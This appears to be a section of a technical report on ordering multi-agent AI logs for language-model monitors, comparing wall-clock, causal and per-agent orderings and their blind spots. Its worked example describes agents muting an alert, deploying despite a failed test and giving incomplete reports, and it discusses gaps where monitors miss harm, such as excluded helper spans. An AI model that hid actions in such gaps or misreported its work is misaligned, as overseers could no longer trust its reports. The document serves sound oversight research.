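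Pausing a machine can cause much larger errors. Proxmox's *fix #5032* explains that when a virtual machine resumes from a saved memory state, its clock continues from the time of the save. The patch adds an option to correct the clock automatically, but leaves it off by default. In *Outdated System Time after Suspension*, a user of the hosting company Fly.io posted a log line that the platform recorded at 18:54:07, when the resumed machine's own clock read 18:20:26. The platform had suspended the machine at 18:20:32, so sorting by the machine's clock would put events from after the pause before it. Sorting by the platform's times would order them correctly. In *Docker Sandbox system time drifts away from host*, a user whose computer had gone to sleep found that the clock read 17:31 inside the sandbox and 20:03 outside it.

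These are individual reports, so we can't tell from them how often such errors happen. But agents pause in normal work, for example to wait for a person's approval, so an operator should at least check the clocks every time an agent resumes. Operators should be even more careful with agents that run on users' own devices. In *Is the Internet Running Late?*, Huston found in 2018 that only 53% of internet-connected devices were within two seconds of his server's clock. Some of the others were wrong by whole hours, probably because of bad date or time settings rather than drift.

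If all the agents run on one machine and the same program stamps their events, they share a clock, which removes most of this problem. Otherwise, it helps to treat each timestamp as a range. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes writing a time t as the interval from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the timestamp's uncertainty. If one event's interval ends before the other's begins, the timestamps support that order. If the intervals overlap, ordering the events requires other evidence, such as a recorded message.

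With an error of up to two seconds in each clock, B's note falls between 10 and 14 seconds and A's read between 13 and 17. These ranges overlap, so the timestamps alone don't establish F2. The deployment falls between 16 and 20 and the unmuting between 38 and 42, so the clock error doesn't affect F3. An operator could mark the first pair as uncertain in the monitor's text. Knowing ε is difficult because, as Elbakoury and Sharma point out, an ordinary timestamp looks the same whether or not the clock behind it is accurate. Their system attaches an estimate of the error to every span. Investigators who reconstruct missing timestamps after an incident face an additional source of error.

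### Neighbours that have nothing to do with each other

Sorting by timestamp can mislead a monitor even when the clocks are perfect, because readers tend to take one line as the reason for the next. In the worked log, B's test fails at 4 seconds and A packages the build at 6 seconds. Someone who reads these lines together may think A packaged the build despite knowing about the failure. But A couldn't have known about it until it read the note at 15 seconds, so packaging the build was reasonable. Only the deployment needs explaining.

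The error can also work in an agent's favour. B unmutes the alert at 40, and A reports "deployed, no errors seen" at 42. This order suggests that A waited until the alert was working and then checked it, but nothing in the log supports that. A may have looked for errors only while the alert was silent, in which case its report is very weak evidence that there were none.

The worked log switches from one agent to another in eight places, and in five of them the events on either side are concurrent. The other three are the launch of B, A's reading of B's note, and B's report to the orchestrator. All eight look the same in the text, so Foldvik's objection to reading causes from timed lists applies here too.

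Elbakoury and Sharma encountered this problem with several customers sharing the same hardware and the same precise clock. Their system never links the operations of different customers, however close together they are. An operator monitoring agents can't use so strict a rule, because the monitor often has to find influence between agents. It would be better to print the sender and receiver of each message and tell the monitor that neighbouring lines may be unrelated. Tests are still needed to show how often language models wrongly link neighbouring lines in concurrent logs, and whether such an instruction would help.

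Clock errors can lead a monitor that relies on timestamp order to falsely accuse an agent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* mentions a case where one wrong clock makes a policy decision appear to come after the action that depended on it. If the decision was an approval, the monitor would conclude that the agent acted before getting permission.

### More agents, more interleaving

A reader can follow each agent when there are two subagents, but this becomes difficult when there are many. If n agents are equally active and their events mix at random, the next line comes from the same agent about 1 time in n, so on average n − 1 lines from other agents separate its consecutive events. That is one line with 2 agents, nine with 10, and ninety-nine with 100. At 200 tokens per line, an agent's consecutive steps in a 100-agent system are almost 20,000 tokens apart.

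Log lines from real agents don't mix at random. An agent that makes many quick tool calls while the others wait for their models will have several lines in a row. But in general, merging the logs puts related steps further apart as the system grows, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work that found harmful sequences harder to recognize when harmless, unrelated subtasks come between the steps. In part of their benchmark, they insert a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with a probability of 50%, so that a monitor can't rely on the harmful steps being next to each other. Those tasks involve a single agent. A monitor of several agents can use their names to separate the lines, but sorting the logs of ten busy agents by timestamp puts far more material into each gap than the benchmark does.

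Merging also makes it harder to score monitors by the position of their first alarm. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the median harm window is 10 messages long for decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, and 2 for prompt injections, in which a tool's output contains the attacker's instruction. With ten equally active agents, these windows would stretch to about 91 and 11 merged lines, most of them from other agents. A monitor that raised its alarm over a harmless line from another agent could get full credit for timing. To avoid this, the scorer would have to check which agent the monitor flagged.

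### When time order works best

Time order works best when the harm lies in the timing itself. Suppose two agents edit the same configuration file within a second, and one overwrites the other's change. Each agent's log shows an ordinary edit, so the fault is visible only when the two edits appear side by side. Similarly, if twenty agents each fail once to log in to the same server within the same second, each failure is unremarkable alone, but twenty on consecutive lines look like an attack. The agents need not have exchanged messages in either case, so the happened-before relation may leave all these events unordered.

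Time order also helps with hidden channels. Without a record linking B's note to A's read, a causal order may put the read first, but accurate timestamps always put the note first. This rules out influence in the opposite direction, though it doesn't prove that the note influenced A. If the two lines are close together, the monitor has a reason to compare the file names.

Current tools for human readers also use time, but they don't merge all events into one list. Agent Timeline, from the software monitoring company Honeycomb, collects the spans of a whole conversation, even if they come from several traces. It groups them by agent name on a timeline that the user can zoom and scroll, so a person can follow one agent and also see what the others were doing at the same moment. A language-model monitor that receives plain text reads a single sequence. The operator can group the log by agent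 and keep the timestamps, but the monitor then has to find overlaps by comparing timestamps that may be thousands of tokens apart.

Sorting by time is probably the best choice for questions about what was happening at a particular moment, when there are only a few agents and their clocks are reliable. It shouldn't be the default for every question, since sorting dated facts by time hardly helped the models that Fatemi and colleagues tested.

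## Sorting by causal order

When B's clock runs seven seconds fast, wall-clock order puts A's read of the file before B's note. A causal order avoids this mistake if the log records that A read what B wrote. It sorts events by their recorded links instead of their clock times, so the reader sees each cause before its effect. The University of Illinois' *CS 425 / ECE 428 Distributed Systems Fall 2018* (2018), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a social network. A comment makes no sense to someone who sees it before the post it answers, but two posts that friends write independently can appear in either order.

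A concurrent log contains many events that are as independent of each other as those two posts. The tie-break rule has to put them in some order, and in the worked log, whether F3 is visible depends on the rule.

### Where the edges come from

The software first turns the log into a graph. It draws an edge from one event to another wherever the log gives a direct reason to say that the first happened before the second. The worked log has thirteen edges, counting the one through the shared file:

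| Source | Edges |
|---|---|
| Each agent's own sequence | O1 → O2; A1 → A2 → A3 → A4; B1 → B2 → B3 → B4 → B5 |
| Launches | O1 → A1; O1 → B1 |
| Reports | A4 → O2; B5 → O2 |
| Shared file | B3 → A2 |

Each agent's log gives the order of its own events. To order launches and reports, the software needs an identifier that links a subagent's file to the tool call that started it.

A message edge should end at the first model call whose input includes the message. Otherwise a monitor might blame the Committer in Bollig's example for ignoring an update that was still in transit.

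Files need more care because a program could match B3 with A2 by the file's name, but the name doesn't show which contents A read. If a third agent overwrote the note at 13 seconds, A's read at 15 would still come after B's write to the same file, but A would never have seen the warning.

Version numbers show whether A had B's note before it deployed. If B's write created version 7 and A read version 7, A had the note. If A read version 6, the note didn't influence A, but the version numbers still show that A opened the file before B added the note, so A didn't ignore the warning.

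### What vector clocks add

Lamport's counters rise along every edge, which is enough to produce a causal order. They don't show which events are concurrent, because an event with a lower count may have happened before another event or may be unrelated to it. A vector clock removes this ambiguity by keeping a separate count for every agent:

1. At each event, an agent adds one to its own entry.
2. Every message carries the sender's whole vector.
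3. The recipient compares that vector with its own, entry by entry, and keeps the larger number each time, before adding one for the receipt.

One event happened before another exactly when none of its entries is larger than the other's and at least one is smaller. Suppose that the shared file passes on B's vector as a message would. With the entries in the order orchestrator, A, B, four events of the worked log get these vectors:

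| Event | Vector |
|---|---|
| B3, B writes the note | (1, 0, 3) |
| A2, A reads the file | (1, 2, 3) |
| A3, A deploys | (1, 3, 3) |
| B4, B unmutes the alert | (1, 0, 4) |

The note happened before the deployment, since no entry of (1, 0, 3) is larger than the matching entry of (1, 3, 3). The deployment and the unmuting are concurrent, because A's entry is larger in one event's vector and B's entry is larger in the other's.

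The last entry of A3 is 3, which by itself shows that B's first three events could have influenced the deployment and that the unmuting could not. An operator could print this beside the deployment, for example as "A could know of B's events up to B3".

The vectors grow with the number of agents. *Lightweight Causal and Atomic Group Multicast*, by Birman, Schiper and Stephenson, reports a similar space overhead for delivering messages in causal order, proportional to the size of the sender's groups. A dozen numbers per event are manageable, but with a thousand agents the vectors would probably take up more of the monitor's input than the events do. It therefore makes sense to keep the vectors in the sorting software and print only the links that matter.

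A vector clock can't make up for a missing edge. If the file doesn't include B's vector, A's read gets (1, 2, 0), and the comparison wrongly marks the read and the note as concurrent.

### Turning the graph into a sequence

The usual method is an algorithm that Arthur Kahn published in 1962:

1. For each event, count the edges that point to it.
2. An event is ready when its count is zero. Choose a ready event, using the tie-break rule if there are several, and write it down.
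3. Subtract one from the count of every event that the chosen event points to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no events are left.

The method's running time is proportional to the number of events and edges, so it is practical for very large logs. The table shows the method's steps on the worked log under two tie-break rules. "A first" breaks every tie between A and B in favor of A's event, and "B first" does the reverse.

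| Line | Ready (A first) | Written (A first) | Ready (B first) | Written (B first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O1 | O1 | O1 | O1 |
| 2 | A1, B1 | A1 | A1, B1 | B1 |
| 3 | B1 | B1 | A1, B2 | B2 mutes the alert |
| 4 | B2 | B2 mutes the alert | A1, B3 | B3 |
| 5 | B3 | B3 | A1, B4 | B4 unmutes the alert |
| 6 | A2, B4 | A2 | A1, B5 | B5 |
| 7 | A3, B4 | A3 deploys | A1 | A1 |
| 8 | A4, B4 | A4 | A2 | A2 |
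| 9 | B4 | B4 unmutes the alert | A3 | A3 deploys |
| 10 | B5 | B5 | A4 | A4 |
| 11 | O2 | O2 | O2 | O2 |

Under "A first", A2 isn't ready on line 3, although A1 is already in the text. The edge from B3 to A2 makes it wait until B has run the tests, muted the alert and written the note. This edge cuts the number of linear extensions from 126 to 45. In all 45, the note comes before A's read, so F2 is visible, and the failed test comes before the deployment, which helps with F1. F4 is also easy to find, since only A1 can come between the failed test and the muting, and it does so in only 10 of the 45.

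F3 is visible only if the deployment falls between the muting and the unmuting, which requires A2 and A3 to both come after B3 and before B4. A1 can then go in any of four places before A2, and A4 in any of three places after A3, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 sequences. In the other 33 sequences, B unmutes the alert before A deploys.

The "B first" sequence is one of the 33. A monitor that reads it sees B mute the alert, unmute it and report "alert fixed", and then sees A deploy. It would reasonably conclude that the alert was working when A deployed. The sequence doesn't break any edge, so the sorting software reports no error.

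Recording the file edge makes F3 harder to find in a randomly chosen causal order. The deployment falls between the muting and the unmuting in 54 of the 126 sequences (43%) without the edge, and in 12 of 45 (27%) with it. The edge pushes A's later events towards the end, and in many of the sequences it rules out, A read the file too early but deployed between the muting and the unmuting.

"A first" shows F3 only by luck. If the agents' names were swapped, the same alphabetical rule would hide it. The rule also makes A's report look worse than it was, because "deployed, no errors seen" appears while the alert is still muted, although according to the timestamps B had unmuted it two seconds before the report.

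Another rule is to stay with the same agent for as long as possible. This makes each agent easier to follow, but it hides F3 whichever agent goes first. If A goes first, the order is O1 A1 B1 B2 B3 B4 B5 A2 A3 A4 O2, and if B goes first, it is the "B first" sequence.

If the algorithm runs out of ready events before it has written every event, the edges form a loop, which means one of them is wrong or a single log entry covers too much. Suppose a log has one entry per agent turn, and agent A asks agent B a question and gets the answer within the same turn. A's entry must then come both before and after B's. Logging the question and the answer as separate entries removes the loop.

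Like wall-clock order, a causally sorted list does not show which events depend on which. The operator can easily fix this by printing each dependency with its event, for example "A2 reads the file (version written in B3)".

### Breaking ties by timestamp

An operator who has timestamps can break ties by always choosing the ready event with the earliest timestamp. If every edge runs from an earlier timestamp to a later one and no two events share a timestamp, this reproduces wall-clock order. The earliest event still to be written is always ready, because everything that must come before it has an earlier timestamp and is already in the text.

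This causal order differs from wall-clock order only where timestamps conflict with the causal edges. On logs with accurate clocks, the monitor would receive the same text in either order, so an experiment comparing the two would find no effect.

With B's clock seven seconds fast, they do differ. A's read is stamped 15 and B's note 19, but the read must come after the note. The sort produces O1 A1 B1 B2 B3 A2 A3 A4 B4 B5 O2, which happens to be the "A first" sequence. It restores F2 and keeps F3 visible. Two pairs are still in the wrong order (A1 with B1, and A4 with B4), but neither affects the four facts.

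The repair depends on the file edge. Without it, the same procedure moves B's report before the orchestrator's reply but leaves A's read before B's note, so A would still appear to the monitor to have deployed without seeing the warning.

### Hidden channels

Of these links, a real log is most likely to lack the one through the file. Cheriton and Skeen raised this problem in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (1993) as a criticism of systems that deliver messages between programs in causal order. These systems handle only messages, but programs also influence each other through shared databases, shared memory and the outside world.

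In one of their examples, a factory has one server that handles a request to start processing a batch and another that handles a request to stop. Both servers update a shared database, which records the start before the stop, and each then announces its change to the other programs. The message system has no record of the database updates, so it treats the announcements as concurrent and may deliver "stop" before "start".

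In another example, the hidden channel is a fire. A furnace controller sends a fire warning, a separate program reports that the fire is out, and the controller sends a second warning when it detects another fire. If the "fire out" message arrives last, the recipient concludes that there is no fire. Delivering the messages to all recipients in the same order doesn't help, because that order may be wrong. The "B first" sequence misleads a monitor in much the same way, because "alert fixed" is the last thing it reads about the alert before the deployment.

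Cheriton and Skeen recommend putting version numbers on the shared data, and argue that these make causal delivery unnecessary. A monitor must still read the log in some order, so the log still has to be sorted, but the version numbers supply edges that the sort would otherwise lack.

But version numbers on the file wouldn't help with F3, because the deployment and the unmuting are related only in that one finished before the other began. This illustrates another of their objections, that programs often need orderings that happened-before can't express. One of their examples is linearizability, which requires, among other things, that if one operation finished before another began, it also comes first in the sequence.

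Cheriton and Skeen add that causal delivery can't even guarantee *causal memory*, a weak rule about which values a program may read from shared memory. *When is causal broadcast not enough for causal memory* (2024) explains why with an example. Two processes independently write 5 and 2 to the same location, and each process keeps its own copy of the memory. The second process then reads 5. A third process reads 2, even though its read comes causally after the second process's read. Causal delivery allows this because the two writes are concurrent and can reach the third process in either order, but causal memory forbids it because the earlier read established that 5 had replaced 2.

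A log should therefore record what each read returned. If two agents write to the same file concurrently, the edges don't order their writes, but a later read shows which write came last. An operator who drops reads from the log to save space loses that evidence.

*False causality* is a less serious problem for logs than for message delivery. Happened-before records only possible influence, so a causal delivery system may hold back a message to wait for an unrelated one. A log's operator sorts events after they have happened, so the sorting doesn't delay any messages. If an edge reflects the real sequence of two events, it also can't put them in the wrong order, even if the first had no effect on the second. However, the monitor might mistake the edge for proof of influence.

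The critique drew an angry reply from Ken Birman, one of the developers of Isis, a toolkit that offered causally ordered messages. His *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism* calls their account distorted and incomplete. MIT CSAIL's *Cheriton and Skeen* (2013), a reading group's notes, reports that he argued that causal ordering should work together with other mechanisms, that the network should spare developers from working out the order, and that Cheriton and Skeen's assumptions about its overhead were wrong. According to the notes, the original paper contains no measurements of that overhead, and developers had mostly chosen performance over strong ordering guarantees, at least for data storage.

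The dispute over overhead matters little when sorting a finished log. Birman's argument about developers still applies, because a developer can't foresee every link that a monitor will need, and doesn't have to if software records message edges automatically. But the software records only the channels it handles, so the hidden-channel objection also still applies.

Agent logs have the same weakness. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods widely record an agent's own model and tool calls but capture interactions between agents less consistently. It points out that recording the activity at both ends of an interaction isn't enough, because the log must also preserve who took part and how they were connected. B3 and A2 are an example of this. The review compared what each method is designed to record, so it didn't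 measure how many edges a typical log lacks.

One system in the survey, AgentSight, observes agents from outside by monitoring their encrypted connections and the operating system's kernel. A kernel-level record could put B's write and A's read in order even if neither agent's log mentioned the other. However, as Wang, Sun and colleagues note, records made from outside usually contain less information about the agents, so the operator would have to work out which agent made each file access.

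### Inferring the edges with a language model

If the log doesn't contain the edges, a language model can try to infer them from the text. Researchers have tried this for failure attribution, the task of naming the agent and the step that caused a multi-agent run to fail. Their usual benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, with 126 from algorithm-generated systems and 58 from a hand-designed system. Human experts marked the cause of each failure, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

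*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, a system for this task. CHIEF first uses a language model to divide the run into subtasks and summarize what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then adds edges between neighbouring subtasks, between agents, and between steps that pass data to one another.

Next, CHIEF describes what success would look like for each subtask and works backwards through the graph, looking for subtasks, agents and steps that don't meet that description. Finally, it checks whether each suspicious step caused the error or only passed it on, and discards errors that the agents later corrected.

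The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the right agent or the exact step. All these methods had access to the correct answer to the task the agents had failed.

| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole log | 50.00 | 5.17 | 61.11 | 13.49 |
| ECHO (summarized context and voting) | 68.40 | 28.10 | 68.80 | 28.80 |
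| FAMAS (repeated replays of the run) | 62.07 | 41.38 | 55.56 | 23.81 |
| GraphTracer (specially trained model) | 74.91 | 28.63 | 76.64 | 49.97 |
| CHIEF, graph only | 37.93 | 18.96 | 66.66 | 24.60 |
| CHIEF, graph and backward search | 51.72 | 22.41 | 61.11 | 34.12 |
| CHIEF, graph and final causal check | 50.00 | 22.41 | 65.07 | 26.98 |
| CHIEF, complete | 77.59 | 29.31 | 76.80 | 52.00 |

The complete system has the best score in three of the four columns. FAMAS finds the exact step more often in hand-crafted runs, but uses about eight times as many tokens there. A monitor rarely has the correct answer to the agents' task, so CHIEF's scores without that answer are more relevant: 72.41% for the agent and 29.31% for the step on hand-crafted runs, and 68.80% and 45.60% on generated ones.

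The graph alone helped much less. On the 58 hand-crafted runs, adding it raised the number of correct steps from 3 to 11 but reduced the number of correct agents from 29 to 22. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that such a dense structure overloads the model unless something guides its reasoning. On the generated runs, the graph alone accounts for less than a third of the total gain in step accuracy. Since they didn't test the other two stages without the graph, we can't tell how much those stages depend on it.

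Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to isolating the effect of the text. They kept the model the same and gave it one of four versions of the run:

- The *raw log* is the original sequence of steps.
- The *structured log* joins consecutive steps of the same agent into one block and leaves their wording alone.
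- The *influence graph* adds a summary of each block, and an edge wherever a later block reused earlier work in a way connected with the failure.
- The *adaptive influence graph* comes from an agent that chooses the blocks and edges separately for each run. A second agent then explores the graph and opens the original steps when it needs them.

The next table gives the percentage of exact steps found on the generated runs, without the correct answer.

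| Version | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.40 | 20.63 | 19.84 |
| Structured log | 48.80 | 48.41 | 45.24 |
| Influence graph | 52.00 | 49.60 | 51.20 |
| Adaptive influence graph | 55.20 | 53.97 | 53.17 |

Every model improved at every step, but the causal edges probably contributed little. Sonnet 4 gained 33 points, 28 of them from the structured log, which adds no edges. Moving from the structured log to the influence graph, which adds summaries as well as edges, raised scores by 1 to 6 points. Opus 5 gave seven more correct answers in 125 runs with the influence graph than with the raw log.

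Bakish and colleagues also ran CHIEF with Opus 5. It found the exact step in 45.24% of the generated runs, slightly less often than Opus 5 did with the raw log. A strong model may be able to work out much of the structure itself, or CHIEF's prompts may suit DeepSeek better. Wang, Wu and colleagues raise the second possibility about their own results with other models.

The adaptive graph helped most with failures late in a run, where an error's consequences can obscure its origin. When the decisive error came at the fifth step or later, Sonnet 4 found it in 10.8% of runs with the raw log and in 40.5% with the adaptive graph. The agent reading the graph answered without checking the original log in only 1.6% of runs, so it used the graph mainly to choose which steps to check. A monitor of concurrent agents could use such a graph the same way, whatever the order of the log text.

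These experiments don't show that a causal order is better for concurrent logs. CHIEF's formulation has exactly one agent act at a time, and the influence graphs start from the same kind of numbered sequence, so no run had concurrent events to rearrange. The models were also told that every run had failed. A monitor reads mostly harmless runs, and if it looked for damaging influences in all of them, it might report some that didn't exist.

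Inferred edges can also be wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an invented edge can distort the final diagnosis, and Bakish and colleagues had no correct graphs to check theirs against. In the worked log, a model might guess that A waited for the alert to come back before deploying, and add an edge from B4 to A3. The edge creates no loop, so Kahn's algorithm would run normally, but only the 33 sequences in which the deployment follows the unmuting would remain. F3 would then disappear under every tie-break rule, including timestamps. Printing inferred edges beside the events, labelled as guesses, is safer than including them in the sort.

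## Grouping by agent or subagent

Wall-clock order and causal order both mix the lines of different agents. Keeping each agent's events together is simpler, because agent software usually stores them that way. Transluce's *Transcript*, part of the documentation for the log-analysis tool Docent, defines a transcript as a sequence of messages from one agent's perspective.

An operator can group a log by agent in three ways:

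- *Blocks* put each agent's events in one passage, and the passages one after another in a single input.
- *Nesting* inserts a subagent's block into the log of the agent that started it, at the point of the launch.
- *Separate calls* give the monitor one agent's log at a time, so that no call contains two agents.

Blocks and nesting give the monitor a joint view, meaning that it sees the events of several agents together. Separate calls don't.

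### The worked log in blocks

Docent uses blocks. Transluce's *Agent Run* describes a run with several agents as a collection of transcripts, which Docent turns into one text for its language model. If the log keeps the contents of the file that A read, the worked log looks like this:

| Block | Events |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | O1 starts A and B; O2 tells the user that all is well |
| A | A1 packages the build; A2 reads "one test fails; alert muted"; A3 deploys; A4 reports "deployed, no errors seen" |
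| B | B1 sees a test fail; B2 mutes the alert; B3 writes the note; B4 unmutes the alert; B5 reports "alert fixed" |

F4 is easy to see in B's block because the failed test and the muting are now on consecutive lines. The block also makes it clear that B's report to the orchestrator is incomplete, since it omits the failed test that B mentioned in the shared file.

A's block shows that A read about the failed test and then deployed, which gives the monitor F1 and F2. The block also casts doubt on A's report. A had read that the alert was muted, and nothing in its block shows that it learned otherwise, so it had little reason to take the absence of an alert as a good sign.

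The monitor can't establish F3 if the text has no timestamps. A knew that B had muted the alert, but B could have unmuted it before the deployment, and B's block doesn't show where the deployment falls. With timestamps, the monitor can see that 18, from A's block, falls between 10 and 40, from B's, and work out that the alert was silent. This is easy with eleven events, but if A and B each had 100 evenly spaced events of 200 tokens, two events from the same moment would be 20,000 tokens apart.

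A log may contain timestamps that don't reach the monitor. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, logs a start time and a completion time for each model call and tool call (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.event*). But in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, the example of the text that Inspect Scout prepares for a monitor gives each message only a number and a role, such as "user". An operator who wants to keep F3 visible should check the rendered text and add the times if they are missing. In *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks*, Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave a monitor several agents' trajectories at once. They grouped the actions by agent and kept the timestamps because they found that this made the monitor's reasoning more coherent.

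### Which block comes first

Grouping fixes the order of events within each block but leaves the order of the blocks open. Docent's code sorts the blocks by creation time and puts any transcript without one at the end. In the worked log, the orchestrator starts A and B in the same event, so a difference of a few milliseconds could determine which of them the monitor reads about first. Sorting by name or finishing time would be just as defensible.

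None of the six possible orders of the three blocks respects the happened-before relation, because the orchestrator's block contains both the first and last events of the log. If that block comes first, the orchestrator's report that all is well appears before any of the work by A and B. If it comes last, all of their work appears before the orchestrator starts them. If it comes between their blocks, one subagent's work appears before the orchestrator starts it, and the other's appears after the orchestrator's report.

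Nesting solves this by splitting the orchestrator's block at the point where it launches a subagent. This requires a record of which agent started which, and at what point. Inspect marks the beginning and end of each span (a stretch of the log that belongs to one agent or operation) and records the identifier of its parent span. One function uses these marks to turn a flat list of events into a tree, and another turns the tree back into a sequence.

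Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file* reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a small companion file beside each subagent's log records the exact tool call that started the subagent. The log's location alone doesn't identify that call.

With the orchestrator's two events at the ends, only two nested sequences are possible, and both are among the 126 linear extensions of the worked log without the file edge:

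| Nested order | Sequence | What the text suggests about the alert |
|---|---|---|
| A's block first | O1 A1 A2 A3 A4 B1 B2 B3 B4 B5 O2 | B muted it after the deployment |
| B's block first | O1 B1 B2 B3 B4 B5 A1 A2 A3 A4 O2 | B had unmuted it before the deployment |

Both suggestions are false. Grouping by agent makes one agent appear to finish before the other starts, so the deployment can never appear between B's muting and unmuting. If the log also links B's note to A's read, only the second sequence is still valid, and that is the same "B first" sequence that misled the monitor in causal order.

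The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of subagents. Ten subagents launched together have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. An operator can't try them all, but can reverse the blocks and run the monitor once more, which would expose some of the verdicts that depend on the order.

Nesting is most accurate when the orchestrator waits for each subagent to finish before doing anything else. Suppose instead the orchestrator tells the user at 20 seconds that the deployment is under way. If the log nests A and B at their launch, this message appears after both of their reports and looks out of date. If the log nests them where their reports arrive, the message looks invented because it appears before any of their work.

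Agents that answer each other cause a similar problem. If B had later read a reply from A in the shared file, neither order of the two blocks would put every write before the read that depended on it. The operator would have to split the blocks, and the more often the agents communicate, the closer the result comes to an interleaved log.

### Reading each agent in a separate call

Inspect Scout can give the monitor each agent's log separately. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* explains how this works:

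1. Scout turns the flat list of events into a tree of spans, which it calls a timeline. Each span represents one use of an agent, a tool or a scorer, and can contain further spans.
2. A setting called *depth* decides which spans the monitor reads. At depth 1 it reads only the top-level agent. At depth 2 it also reads the subagents which that agent started directly. By default there is no limit.
3. Scout puts the same question to the monitor about each span, for example whether the agent did anything harmful.
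4. Each span gets its own answer, and Scout collects the answers without combining them.

If a span is too long for the monitor, Scout splits it and combines the answers for its parts. It doesn't combine answers across spans, so the monitor can return four separate verdicts for an orchestrator with three subagents.

In the worked log, a depth setting of 1 limits the monitor to the orchestrator's log, which shows none of the four facts. Operators should record which version of Scout they used, because the same depth may select different agents in different versions. In version 0.4.31, released on 6 May, Meridian Labs (2026) redefined depth to count only levels of spans that the scanner can read.

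At the default depth, the monitor reads the worked log in three calls. It finds F4 in the call with B's log. In the call with A's log, it finds F1 and F2 if the log kept the file's contents. If the log kept only the file's name, A appears to package a build, open a file and deploy, which is unremarkable. In a joint view, the monitor could look for the same file name in B's block, but this call does not include that block.

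No single call can establish F3, even with perfect timestamps. One call has the time of the deployment, and another has the times of the muting and unmuting. The first might infer from the note that the alert was still silent, but it can't confirm this. Flagging the run if any call raises an alarm wouldn't help, because neither call has enough information to raise this one.

Such a rule also produces more false alarms as the number of agents grows. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless logs, independently of one another, it has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.98^80) of flagging at least one of 80 harmless logs. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole run at 2%, the operator would have to lower the rate for each log to about 0.025%, and the monitor would then miss more real harm.

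The main practical advantage of separate calls is that a monitor checking agents while they work has less to read. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a monitor rereads the whole history at every message, the total amount it reads grows with the square of the history's length. For ten agents with 100 messages each, rereading the combined log after every message means reading about 500,000 messages in total. Rereading only the log of the agent that has just acted reduces this to about 50,000. The saving is much smaller for a monitor that reads each log once, after the run, because it reads the same events either way.

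### Helper agents that the monitor never reads

Scout excludes some agents from scanning at every depth to keep the monitor on the substantive work. These are single-turn helpers with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which Scout classifies as "utility" spans. Meridian Labs' examples are a helper that writes a title for the conversation and one that checks commands before the main agent runs them.

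Excluding spans makes sense for titles but is riskier for the command checker, which is itself a safety measure. Someone could plant text in a command that persuades the checker to approve it. The main agent's log would show that the command ran, but the checker's reasons for approving it might exist only in the excluded span. The monitor could also miss an objection from the checker if a software fault let the command through anyway.

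The criteria also concern form, and an agent that answers once under its own system prompt can still do something important. If an orchestrator asked such an agent to write a phishing email, Scout might classify the agent as a helper. If the agent returned the email as its answer, the orchestrator's log would still contain the email, but it might not contain the instructions and any reasoning that produced it.

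LangSmith, LangChain's tool for tracing agents, lets developers make similar exclusions by hand. LangChain's *messages view integrations* recommends this for calls such as classification, safety filters and guardrail decisions. These calls stay visible elsewhere in LangSmith but not in the conversation transcript, so a monitor that receives only the transcript would miss them. Scout marks its helpers in the tree instead of deleting them, so an operator can write a second scanner that includes the helpers that make safety decisions and leaves out the ones that write titles.

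### Separate lanes on a shared axis

People who read logs on a screen can have both grouping and a common timeline. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a package built on Scout that draws each agent in a separate lane above a shared axis. The axis counts model turns, so each model call that produces output gets the next number, whichever agent made it.

Pilditch and colleagues warn against reading the shared axis as a clock. A turn's position on it doesn't establish how much time passed, the exact order of events in different lanes, or whether two agents worked at the same time. One reason is that when the software reconstructs the run, it may place a subagent's activity after the event that started it.

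If each event in the worked log counts as one turn, and the software puts A's events after the launch and B's events after A's, then A deploys at turn 4 and B mutes the alert at turn 7. The chart shows the deployment three turns before the muting, but A actually deployed eight seconds after B muted the alert. A language model that receives turn numbers instead of timestamps could also conclude that the deployment came first.

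In the package's main example, an agent working on a machine-learning research project deployed subagents 79 times, and 89% of the run's 13 million tokens came from delegated work. A monitor that read only the orchestrator's log would therefore miss most of the run.

Pilditch and colleagues also matched each recorded file read with earlier writes by other agents or separately logged tasks. They found 922 such links among 131 logs, 346 of them between two subagents. Each link connects two logs, so if the monitor read each log in a separate call, no call would contain both the write and the read. A joint view that shows the logs in blocks contains both, but often far apart. A draft of one section of the paper accounts for 102 of the links.

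The count doesn't show how often one agent influenced another, because an agent may read a file and not use it. It is also incomplete. Pilditch and colleagues say their method missed some shell commands and direct messages, and they recommend recording file versions and what each read returned.

### What each agent knew

The best argument for grouping is that an agent's own log is the closest record of what the agent saw. It normally opens with the agent's instructions, then lists messages and tool results in the order the agent received them. In the Committer's log from Bollig's example, the late update comes after the merge, so the monitor can judge the decision to merge without comparing clocks.

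Clock errors don't disturb the order inside a block. Even if B's clock runs seven seconds fast, A's block still shows A reading the warning and then deploying. The wrong timestamps can mislead a monitor only when it compares blocks.

Grouping also removes some false connections, such as the apparent one in wall-clock order between B's failed test and A's packaging of the build. The worked log switches between agents eight times in wall-clock order, three times with nesting and twice in blocks, so grouping leaves fewer places where a monitor could wrongly connect neighbouring lines from different agents.

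An agent's intentions are also easier to judge from its own log. B's instructions include quieting a noisy alert, so muting it may have been a crude attempt to follow them. If the software records the agent's reasoning, Scout includes it by default, so the monitor can read B's reasoning between the failed test and the muting.

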